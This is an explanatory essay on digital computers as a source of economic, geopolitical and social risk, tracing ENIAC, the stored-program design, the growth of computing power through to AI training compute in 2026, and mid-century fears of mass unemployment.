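# Digital computers as a source of economic, geopolitical and social risk, and how they led to concerns about AI

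## What a digital computer is and how it can create risk

A digital computer is a machine that stores data and instructions as discrete symbols, usually the digits 0 and 1, and can carry out any procedure written as a program. The first electronic ones ran in the 1940s, Colossus for British codebreakers and ENIAC for the United States Army. Within a few years people began to worry that such machines would put workers out of their jobs and make wars deadlier. Later they worried that governments would use computers to watch citizens, that faults would spread from one machine to the next, and that a machine might one day act against the wishes of the people who built it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work once thought to need human intelligence. It runs on digital computers, and present concerns about it come partly from these older fears.

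### One machine, many tasks

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, each holding a number. The processor, the part that does the arithmetic, fetches the instruction in cell 1, carries it out, moves to cell 2, and so on down the row unless an instruction sends it somewhere else. Suppose a firm pays $10 an hour, plus an extra $5 for each hour beyond forty. A program for one employee's weekly pay could look like this:

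| Cell | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply cell 20 by cell 21; put the answer in cell 24 |
| 2 | Subtract cell 22 from cell 20; put the answer in cell 25 |
| 3 | If cell 25 is zero or less, jump to cell 6 |
| 4 | Multiply cell 25 by cell 23; put the answer in cell 25 |
| 5 | Add cell 25 to cell 24; put the answer in cell 24 |
| 6 | Print cell 24 |
| 7 | Stop |
| 20 | 45 (hours worked) |
| 21 | 10 (dollars an hour) |
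| 22 | 40 (hours before overtime starts) |
| 23 | 5 (extra dollars per overtime hour) |

For 45 hours the machine computes 450, finds 5 hours of overtime, multiplies them by 5 to get 25, and prints 475. For 38 hours the subtraction gives −2, so the jump in cell 3 skips the overtime steps and the machine prints 380. Without such a jump, a computer could only run down a fixed list of sums and could not change its next step based on the results so far.

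The instructions are also numbers, stored in the same memory as the wages. If 3 is the code for "multiply", cell 1 might hold 3202124, which means "multiply the numbers in cells 20 and 21 and put the answer in cell 24". A programmer can therefore change the machine's task by writing new numbers into memory, without rebuilding the machine. The same few operations used for payroll can also calculate an artillery shell's path or find a person's record. For the shell, the instructions work out how far it moves in a hundredth of a second, adjust its speed for drag and gravity, and jump back to the start until its height reaches zero. For the record, the programmer codes letters as numbers and has the machine subtract the name sought from each name on file, since a difference of zero means a match.

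This is the stored-program design. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, it was first described in 1945, in the mathematician John von Neumann's draft report on a planned machine called EDVAC. Nearly every computer since has followed it, as Science News' *Now that computers connect us all, for better and worse, what’s next?* points out. Economists call the computer a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the other usual example. The speed and cost of computers have improved for eighty years.

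The machine can also do every step of the arithmetic correctly and still print the wrong wages. If a typist enters 4 instead of 40 in cell 22, it prints $655 for the 45-hour week and overpays nearly everyone else on the list. Unless a programmer has added a check, only a person who knows what wages ought to look like will notice the error.

### ENIAC

ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer), the machine that introduced most of the public to electronic computing, came just before this design. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School built it for the Army's Ordnance Department between July 1943 and the autumn of 1945, and the War Department (1946) announced it the following February. It filled a 30-by-50-foot room, weighed 30 tons and used about 18,000 vacuum tubes as switches.

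The Army wanted firing tables, without which gun crews could not use a new artillery piece. *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995), a history of the machine's public debut, cites an estimate that each pairing of gun and shell required two to four thousand trajectories. People with the job title "computer", most of them women with college degrees, calculated these using desk calculators. One person needed about three days to calculate the trajectory of a shell that spent 30 seconds in the air, while ENIAC took 20 seconds. Counting eight-hour days, ENIAC was more than 4,000 times faster, though this slightly overstates the gain. According to the War Department, ENIAC's first problem would have taken a trained person 100 years and was done in two weeks. The electronic calculation took only two hours of that time, and human work, such as reviewing results and handling the details of operation, already took up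 the rest.

One reason is that ENIAC did not keep its program in memory. The War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946) describes how a scientist wrote down the equations, broke them into a sequence of additions, multiplications and transfers, and then had the machine prepared by setting switches and connecting its units. ENIAC had a wide range because it could compare two numbers and select between two courses of calculation, as cell 3 does above, but changing its task still required physical work on the machine.

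The Army paid for ENIAC, which cost about $400,000 according to the War Department and $500,000 according to Martin. It is hard to see who else would have paid for it. Martin lists Vannevar Bush at MIT and Howard Aiken at Harvard, who both built rival calculating machines, among the scientists who thought the project wasted government money. Colonel Paul Gillon, the project's sponsor in the Army, said part of his role was fighting off competing wartime projects that looked more urgent. ENIAC was finished too late for the war, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

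### How a calculation becomes a harm

The payroll program can't hurt anyone until a person or machine acts on its output. *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (Berkeley, 1949), the first popular book on computers, argues that a machine that only produces information can still do harm, because people build such machines in order to act on what they produce. A guided missile, for example, has a computer in it only so that it can reach its target. Berkeley thought that calling these machines harmless because information is just an arrangement of marks dodged the issue. He was therefore concerned with the combination of a machine that thinks and a machine that acts, which he called a "robot machine", though he allowed that the acting part could also be a human being.

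If that is right, the same model of computer can be harmless in one building and dangerous in the next, so judging its risk means looking at its connections. The main questions are what the computer does, what depends on it, who is exposed to its mistakes, and whether anyone can catch them in time. The answers are reassuring for the payroll error, though they look worse for other connections. The payroll machine multiplies hours by rates, wages depend on it, and the firm and its staff are exposed, but a clerk can spot the error before payday or recover the money afterwards.

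| Connected to | What the computer does | What depends on it | Who is exposed | Can anyone catch a mistake in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory | Starts motors, opens valves | Production and jobs | Workers on the floor, and those it replaces | Often, if someone can stop the line |
| A missile warning centre | Separates signs of attack from noise | A decision to launch weapons | Whole populations | Only within minutes |
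| A file on a citizen | Matches names to records | Loans, employment, police attention | The person on file | Perhaps never, if that person cannot see the file |
| Another computer | Passes on data and instructions | Every machine further along | People with no dealings with the first machine | Not if the fault travels faster than staff can react |

The last column is probably the most important. The same typing error could cause a wrong wage or a false missile warning, but people have less time to find the error behind a missile warning. People buy computers for their speed, and that speed tends to reduce the time they have to catch mistakes.

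How the harm starts matters as well. Writers on AI risk commonly distinguish accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, from misuse, in which someone uses a system for a malicious purpose (*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*). Both also happen with older computers. The missing zero in cell 22 is an accident. A clerk who adds an instruction that sends the odd cents from each pay packet to his own account is misusing the machine, which works exactly as he intends.

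Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this pair is too narrow, since AI could, for instance, destabilise nuclear deterrence in a way that fits neither heading. This kind of risk is usually called structural risk. For example, two hostile states might each computerise their warning systems so that they can launch sooner. Each would be better protected against a surprise attack, given what the other is doing, but would have less time to check whether a signal is false. Neither government would want this situation, but neither could safely reverse it alone.

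Real events often have more than one of these causes. In the example, a false signal would be an accident, while the shortage of time to examine it would come from the rivalry. Separating the causes is still useful because they need different remedies. Better testing will not stop the dishonest clerk, and neither testing nor locks will slow down two states that are racing each other.

### The "electronic brain" in the newspapers

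Reporters in February 1946 were more interested in whether ENIAC could think. Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from that year and the next and sorted the words in their headlines. "Brain" and "robot" appeared repeatedly. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* ran "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", and a writer in the *Los Alamos Times* called the machine "a mathematical Frankenstein". But hardly any of the headlines Martin reprints warn of a specific harm. The closest is a line in the *Philadelphia Record*, meant as praise, about ENIAC doing the work of 20,000 people.

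The people closest to ENIAC objected. John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told a schoolchild who wrote to him that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, not algebra, so the country would need more trained mathematicians. The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, wrote to the London *Times* to complain about the phrase "electronic brain". The American magazine *Time* wrote that ENIAC did nothing mysterious. In its announcement, the War Department cautioned that the machine could not do creative thinking, but also introduced it as "this mathematical robot". Martin suggests that the organisers wanted a dramatic event, partly to answer the project's critics and partly to win public support for spending on its successor. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* adds that presenting ENIAC as an autonomous, intelligent machine hid the work of the six women who operated it.

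Martin argues that these headlines shaped public opinion for decades, and cites surveys from 1963 to 1991 in which a significant number of people still agreed that computers were awesome thinking machines. The surveys show that the image lasted, but they are weaker evidence that the 1946 headlines caused it, since films and novels had depicted thinking machines for years before and continued to do so afterwards.

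### Berkeley on social control

Berkeley embraced the word "brain". He defined a mechanical brain as any machine that handles information, moves it automatically and has flexible control over the order of its steps. By that definition, running the payroll program counts as thinking, which few people would now accept. His last chapter, on how society might control the machines, has held up better because its argument does not depend on calling them brains.

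He named two main threats, physical danger and unemployment. He doubted that robot machines would be dangerous "of their own 'free will'", a possibility that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener would soon take more seriously. He thought the danger came from antisocial people getting access to the controls. He proposed that most machines be privately owned and publicly regulated, as railways and banks already were. The Department of Defense would control guided missiles and automatic gunfire. Abroad, an international agency would inspect the factories that made such weapons. It would also inspect the problems being solved on large computers, because scientists were using them to design weapons of mass destruction. The profits from automation would go partly to inventors and partly to everyone else, and people who lost their jobs would receive help.

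Berkeley wrote that all of this assumed men were reasonable, and he thought that mostly they were not. He expected ignorance to fade, but thought prejudice and narrow loyalties would be harder to overcome. He could think of no organised group with both the strength and the vision to solve the problem; the United Nations might have some of the vision but lacked the power. His two threats do not obviously cover a mistake in a program or a government's file on a citizen. He also did not discuss a technical difficulty with the inspection scheme. A program in memory is a string of numbers, and an inspector would have to work out whether it described a bomb or a jet engine.

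### Von Neumann's case against bans

Six years later von Neumann, who had drafted the EDVAC report, took a bleaker view of control in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay published in the business magazine *Fortune* in June 1955. He described a crisis that "does not arise from accidental events or human errors". He was by then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, and he wrote about nuclear power and control of the climate as well as computers. He reported that machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes were performing millions of operations a second with a few errors per day or week, and he expected them to run industrial processes and assist economic planning.

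He saw the problem as structural in the sense above. Human reaction times set the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mainly let people do things on a larger scale in the same time. States and industries had expanded over more territory, which had absorbed the tensions. Now technology's effects were global, and there was no room left to expand. The most useful techniques could also be the most destabilising, so the problem did not come from just a few harmful inventions.

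He thought banning dangerous technologies was a "pseudosolution". The parts of technology and science are so intertwined that in the long run only a halt to all progress would work. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that even military secrecy keeps them apart for perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last much longer. Because the forbidden techniques have military value, each state would gain by cheating, so enforcement would have to be worldwide. An authority able to enforce the ban could exist only if international problems had already been solved. His most important objection was that prohibition went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened. He thought abolishing war would be better, but doubted that the revulsion left by the last one would endure. He concluded that the only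 remaining option was "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment".

The point about closeness is strongest for computers, because a government cannot ban ballistics calculations while allowing payroll ones when the two differ only in the numbers in memory. The rest of the argument is weaker. Von Neumann did not count a restriction that fails after some years as a solution, yet he granted that in military matters a gain of even a few years may be important. Governments that later restricted sales of fast computers to their rivals wanted such a gain. He also underestimated what states would agree to. In 1972 they concluded a treaty banning biological weapons without a biological war to prompt them. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, cheating as he had predicted, but most of the other signatories appear to have kept to the ban.

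## How fast computing power has grown

Von Neumann thought secrecy could keep military techniques separate from civilian ones for perhaps five years. The value of such a delay depends on how fast the technology is improving, and computers have improved faster than any other product on record. Between 1985 and 1995, a buyer who waited five years got about forty times as much calculation for the same money, after inflation. This figure is calculated from the longest data series on the subject, in economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007).

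### A person with a pencil as the unit

Nordhaus measured computing power relative to one person calculating by hand, so that he could compare clerks, adding machines and desktop computers. A person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them has a computing power of one. Nordhaus found usable prices and speeds for 253 devices, the latest from 2006.

No single test suits all of these devices. For early adding machines he used the time they took to add. One way to compare them with computers is a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

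power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The first bracket increases with the size of a machine's memory and the length of the numbers it can handle. The second is the average time per operation when a machine does seven additions for every multiplication. For a person, this is about 16 seconds. For computers from the war until about 1975, Nordhaus used a similar formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had fitted to the performance of real machines. For later computers, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that include file compression, chess and fluid simulation. He then scaled these measures to one another to get a continuous index.

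A 1.7 GHz Dell desktop scores 4.1 × 10¹¹ on this index, so a person would need 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds to do what it does in one second. That is about 13,000 years of nonstop work, or about 57,000 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus ran a trillion additions on the Dell in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. With those times, Moravec's formula gives 4.7 × 10¹¹, close to the index. The machine's lead over a person is smaller on arithmetic alone. A person would need about 700 years to match one second of the Dell's additions (3.2 billion) and about 4,200 years to match one second of its multiplications. The rest of the 13,000 years presumably comes from the credit for memory and word length, so the figure measures more than speed.

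### The break in 1944

Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Speed alone increased by a factor of about 2 trillion. The cost of a calculation after inflation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. The hours of work needed to pay for it fell even more, by a factor of about 73 trillion, because wages rose faster than prices. A million seconds of hand calculation, or 278 hours of work, cost about $460 in 2006 prices. By 2006 a computer could do the same amount for about six billionths of a cent.

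Nearly all of the growth in computing power came after the Second World War. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs reported that a column of figures that took a clerk nine minutes to add by hand took a minute and a half with one of its adding machines. The calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four out of five contests.

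A statistical test for the year in which the trend changed picked 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. Work on ENIAC was then under way. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, which this table converts to ordinary ones:

| Period | Fall in the cost of a calculation, per year | Calculation per dollar, multiplied each year by | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 1.01 | More than a century |
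| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.57 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.53 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.44 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 2.10 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.84 | 14 months |

Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed in the middle of the period. Even in the slowest decade, progress was fast by the standards of other technologies. Electricity became about 6% cheaper a year relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction, while computing became about 37% cheaper a year in the six decades after the Second World War.

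As computers became cheaper, people also used many more of them. Nordhaus estimated that in 1900 the United States had about a thousandth of a unit of computing power per hour worked. By the middle of the century it had about one unit, equivalent to a second person doing sums alongside every worker, and by 2005 it had about a trillion. If the risk from a computer depends on what people connect it to, the growth in their number is probably the more important trend, because it brought computers into places where nobody would have bought a machine as expensive as ENIAC.

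### How far to trust the trillions

The early data are poor. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for the same machine could differ by a factor of three. An error of that size matters little here because the typical device in his sample was about 18 times as fast as a person between 1900 and 1939 and about 118,000 times as fast in the 1950s.

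The changing benchmarks are a harder problem. Ideally a benchmark would weight each task by its economic importance, but none of them does, and one widely used test of desktop computers included quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics. Nordhaus also compared two tests on the same 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999. One showed performance per dollar improving by 46% a year and the other by 27%, and he never found out why they differed.

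Nordhaus thought the index probably understates progress, because each benchmark contains only tasks that computers could do at the time. An index based on today's tasks would have fallen faster, since for most of the period no computer could do them at any price. The index also leaves out software, networks, reliability and size. But a trillion times more calculation is not worth a trillion times as much, and Nordhaus expected the value of an extra calculation to have fallen about as fast as its cost. Computers were also such a small part of the capital stock that their effect on the wider economy was delayed by decades.

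### Moore's law

Moore's law, the usual explanation for these gains, covers only part of the period. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, and later ones used transistors, which are small electrical switches. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors on one piece of silicon. In 1965, when chips were a few years old, Gordon Moore observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year. He expected the number to reach 65,000 by 1975, ten doublings from roughly 64. When he wrote the paper, computing had already been getting cheaper by about a third a year for two decades.

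Sources disagree about how Moore revised his forecast in 1975. Nordhaus gives a doubling every 18 months. The original text, which WikiChip quotes, suggests that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. Moore insisted that he had never said 18 months, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019). People usually trace that number to David House, an executive at the chipmaker Intel, who was forecasting chip performance, not the number of transistors on a chip. The mistake matters because, over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives about a hundredfold increase, while doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase.

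Part of the increase in components per chip came from making the circuits smaller. Moore (1975) reports in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* that the lines on the first integrated circuits of 1961 were about 25 micrometres wide, and those on a 1975 memory chip were 5. Making the lines and the gaps between them five times narrower let manufacturers fit 25 times as many components into the same area. But annual doubling from 1959 to 1975 implied a 65,000-fold increase, so the remaining factor of about 2,600 had to come from larger chips and less wasteful designs.

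Smaller transistors are cheaper because a factory processes a whole wafer of silicon at once. If the wafer costs about the same to process but carries four times as many transistors, each one costs about a quarter as much. Smaller transistors also switch faster because they need less electric charge to turn on or off.

### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor works in time with a clock, and for decades the simplest way to speed it up was to run the clock faster. The median clock speed in Nordhaus's sample rose from 182 million cycles a second in the 1990s to 1.8 billion in the years 2000 to 2006. Faster switching produces more heat, but shrinking the transistors had kept this under control. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

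P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose an engineer halves every dimension of the transistor and halves the voltage too. The capacitance halves, V² falls to a quarter, and the clock can run twice as fast, so each transistor uses ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼ of the power. Four of them now fit where one did before, and the chip gives off the same heat per square millimetre at twice the speed. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

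Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage, which could not continue because below a certain voltage a transistor no longer switches off properly and leaks current all the time. If the voltage stays the same, the same calculation gives ½ × 1 × 2 = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, and with four in the same space the chip produces four times the heat. Dennard scaling ended around 2004, according to Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards. A good desktop chip of 2005 ran at about 3 billion cycles a second, and twenty years later few ran at more than twice that.

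Moore's law continued, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. A payroll for a thousand employees is easy to divide because no one's wages depend on anyone else's, but calculating the path of an artillery shell is hard to divide because each step starts from the result of the one before.

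### The slowdown in ordinary processors

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching processors' benchmark scores to their retail prices. They used separate scores for how fast a system finishes one task and how many tasks it finishes in a given time. From about 2005, single-task speed grew more slowly, while the number of tasks per hour kept growing at nearly its old rate until about 2015, as one would expect from a switch to more cores.

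The cost of computation, averaged over four benchmarks, fell by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015, and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. (The published rates look much smaller because they are base-10 logarithms.) The abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but by these figures the annual decline was already about half as fast in 2005–2015 as in 2000–2005.

The last figure probably exaggerates the slowdown. On one of the four benchmarks, for single tasks on numbers with a decimal part, costs rose by about 15% a year after 2015, perhaps because of demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic. On the other three, costs fell by an average of about 9% a year. The sample is also mostly servers, so it may not represent laptops or phones well.

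Meanwhile, buyers were moving some of their work to a different kind of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs were first designed for video games and do many similar calculations at once, which is also what AI software needs. Their cost per calculation fell by about 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% a year from then to 2022. Coyle and Hampton combined the figures for both kinds of chip and found that the overall cost fell by between 4% and 17% a year after 2015, depending on how much of the world's computing they assumed GPUs did, since no one has good data on that share.

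### AI chips and training compute since 2020

AI developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal part. The growth rates below come from *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks training compute, chip sales and data centres.

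A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every T years, where gᵀ = 2, so T = ln 2 ÷ ln g. Training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, so it doubles every 0.693 ÷ 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
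| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 21 months |

The largest estimate for any model so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Our World in Data. Nordhaus's Dell, at 3.2 billion operations a second, would have needed about nine billion years to do that many. A language model that Johns Hopkins University published in September 2010 took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The figure therefore grew 17-billion-fold in sixteen years, or by a factor of about 4.4 a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2010. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no figure.

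AI data centres have also grown. In September 2024 the largest, Colossus 1, had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI found that the record then doubled about every seven months, and by November 2026 it had reached the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, at Colossus 2 in Memphis. Growth in sales of new capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant.

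### Better chips or more money

Chip performance per dollar is the most comparable of these figures to Nordhaus's series. It grows 1.49 times a year, so the cost of a calculation falls by about 33% a year. This is roughly the pace of the 1950s and 1960s, so AI chips seem not to have slowed as ordinary processors did. Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% for the annual gain. Progress was uneven, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a rapid rise as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

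Training compute grows 5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold. Spending on each training run must therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49), as developers use more chips or run them for longer. This estimate is rough because the two rates cover different years, but it is close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs.

Other data show the same pattern. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer training runs (1.53). On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the total. In the first quarter of 2023, the world spent about $3.8 billion on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, and in the last quarter of 2025 it spent about $60 billion, a 16-fold rise after inflation. Over the same period, performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold.

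The growth that Nordhaus measured came from the falling price of a calculation, which let everybody afford more computing and spread computers to small firms and homes. When growth comes from larger budgets instead, the extra computing goes to the few companies that can pay for it. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

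Growth through spending may also run out sooner. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first. On current trends the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. Budgets are limited too. If costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would be followed in three years by one costing $43 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes the organization's June 2026 projection that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year. These companies can borrow to spend more, but not indefinitely. If budgets and run lengths both stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as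 chips improve, and its doubling time would lengthen from five months to about twenty-one months.

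## Computers and the fear of mass unemployment

During the 1950s and 1960s computing became about a third cheaper every year, so employers who paid people to calculate, file or copy had a growing reason to buy a machine instead. In 1949 Berkeley had named unemployment as one of the two main dangers of computers, and in 1964 a group of well-known Americans warned that computers would soon need hardly any human labour. Employment in the United States has instead grown since then, from about 70 million people to more than 160 million. But computers changed which skills employers would pay for, and wages fell behind for many people whose work the machines took over.

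### How a machine removes jobs

The number of jobs in a task depends on how much of it people want done and how long it takes:

jobs = output × hours per unit ÷ hours per worker

Suppose a billing company has 100 clerks who each work 40 hours a week. Each bill takes six minutes, so they produce 40,000 bills a week. A computer then cuts the time per bill to three minutes. If the company still sells 40,000 bills a week, it needs only 50 clerks. It needs all 100 only if it sells 80,000.

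How much more it sells depends on the price. Suppose a bill used to cost $1 to produce, including 60 cents in wages. Wages now come to 30 cents and the computer adds 5, so the cost falls to 75 cents. For a price cut of a quarter to double sales, each 1% off the price would have to bring in about 2.4% more business. That might happen with something people want but can't afford, such as long-distance telephone calls in the 1950s, but it is unlikely with bills.

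Jobs can also appear elsewhere. If sales stay at 40,000, the company lays off 50 clerks who earned $240 a week each, or $12,000 in total. Its customers save $10,000 a week and the computer's maker receives $2,000, so other people now have that $12,000, enough to pay 50 workers somewhere else. But the clerks have stopped spending it, so their grocers and landlords lose as much business as other firms gain. The 50 jobs return only if total spending does not fall in the meantime, perhaps because the clerks have savings, firms borrow to invest, or the government cuts taxes.

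New tasks also help offset the job losses. Somebody has to program and repair the computers, and cheap billing may make new businesses possible, such as credit card companies. But these new jobs may not go to the clerks who lost theirs, or pay as well.

### Wiener's letter to Walter Reuther

On 13 August 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. Wiener had recently published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and feedback in machines and animals, and a large company had asked him whether it should start making automatic controls. His letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, describes the advice he could have given, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer and feed it readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells. The computer would move the shafts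 of other machines, and sensors would report the shafts' positions back so that it could correct its errors. Manufacturers could mass-produce the computer because a new program would adapt it to a different factory.

Wiener expected this to lead to "the factory without employees", and gave the car assembly line as his example. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, but that large-scale industrial unemployment could follow within two years if a war forced employers to replace mobilised workers quickly. He had refused to help the company, but he knew that others would soon have the same ideas. He therefore offered to support Reuther's union whether it chose to help produce the machines and keep the profits for labour, or to try to suppress the idea.

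The Korean War began ten months later and unemployment fell to about 3%, though the mobilisation was much smaller than in the Second World War. Wiener's approach to the unions led to no joint plan. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a forum post on how his forecast fared, a first wave of automation from the 1960s put more than a million factory workers out of work, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but the long-run effect on overall unemployment seems to have been much smaller.

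Wiener also wrote in the letter that any labour competing with slave labour, human or mechanical, must accept the working conditions of slaves. This claim, which has aged better, is about pay and conditions and could be true even if everybody had a job.

### The Triple Revolution

In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden, published a statement on upheavals in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. Most of the statement was about cybernation, which the committee argued could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Because most people needed jobs to be able to buy things, the committee argued, replacing workers would also reduce demand, leaving factories idle while people went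 without goods.

The committee's main evidence was that output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade. The official count of the unemployed was 4 million, but the committee put the number of people who wanted jobs at more than 8 million, because many had given up looking. It also calculated that of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 through its own efforts.

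The committee concluded that the link between jobs and income was breaking, and that the government should guarantee every person and family "an adequate income as a matter of right". For the transition, it proposed training 100,000 more teachers a year, building up to a million low-cost homes a year, and spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, which it estimated would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs. Two members, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected that this programme belonged to the old economy, since machines would take any new conventional jobs. The committee rejected calls to slow technology down, but wanted the government to use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of cybernation.

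The evidence was thin for such a large conclusion. Three years of fast productivity growth prove little, particularly after a recession, when firms get more out of their existing staff as orders recover. The trend since 1947 was 3.2% a year, not far below 3.5%. The count of hidden unemployment was more convincing, but weak demand for labour discourages people from looking for work, whatever its cause.

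The sociologist Daniel Bell attacked the statement in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He pointed out that productivity had grown fastest on farms, by 5.7% a year from 1947 to 1959, for reasons unrelated to computers, while in manufacturing it had grown by about 2.5%. The Labor Department studied 36 large industries and found that only 14 could use computers to control production, and eight of those, such as oil refining, were already highly mechanised. In ten federal agencies that used computers heavily, with 1,325,000 employees, the machines had displaced 1,628 people in three years, and at most 2% of those had lost their jobs.

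Bell attributed the result to the agencies' growth, and he expected that banks could absorb computers for the same reason. He admitted that the effects could be cruel in a trade that was not growing. Computers linked to typewriters were about to wipe out the skilled craft of setting newspaper type, and the best he could suggest was that unions negotiate a pace of change that matched retirements.

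### The Commission's answer

Congress had meanwhile set up a commission, on which Bell himself served. Its fourteen members also included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson of IBM, who stayed out of any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) applied the arithmetic of the billing company to the whole country. Unemployment falls only if

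growth of output > growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − decline in hours worked

From 1953 to 1960 output grew by 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose from 2.9% to 5.6%. The Commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth each year would have prevented the rise. Over seven years the extra growth would have added up to 2.8 points, close to the 2.7-point rise in unemployment. A small annual shortfall in spending was therefore enough to cause the unemployment that had frightened people.

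The calculation would give the same result if productivity had grown 0.4 points more slowly, so it can't show whether machines or weak spending caused the unemployment. The Commission accepted that "arithmetic is not enough". It thought that deliberately slowing productivity growth would be disastrous for living standards, and that the government should therefore raise spending instead.

The Commission's best evidence was that unemployment fell while it was meeting. Congress had cut taxes in early 1964 to raise spending. Unemployment was 5.1% when the law creating the Commission passed that August and 4.0% when the members finished their report in February 1966, although productivity was still rising. The people who gained most were those whom computers were supposed to have made unemployable. During 1965, the unemployment rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% for people with eight years of schooling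 or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% for college graduates. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue, in which employers start with the applicants they like best and go further back only when they need more people. When employers need few workers, people with little schooling look unemployable because they are at the back of the queue, even though employers would hire them if demand rose.

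The war in Vietnam complicates this because, as the Commission acknowledged, military spending was also pushing unemployment down. The military purpose of some of the spending hardly affects whether spending can create jobs in an age of computers, but it matters more for the Commission's confidence that governments would keep spending high enough in peacetime.

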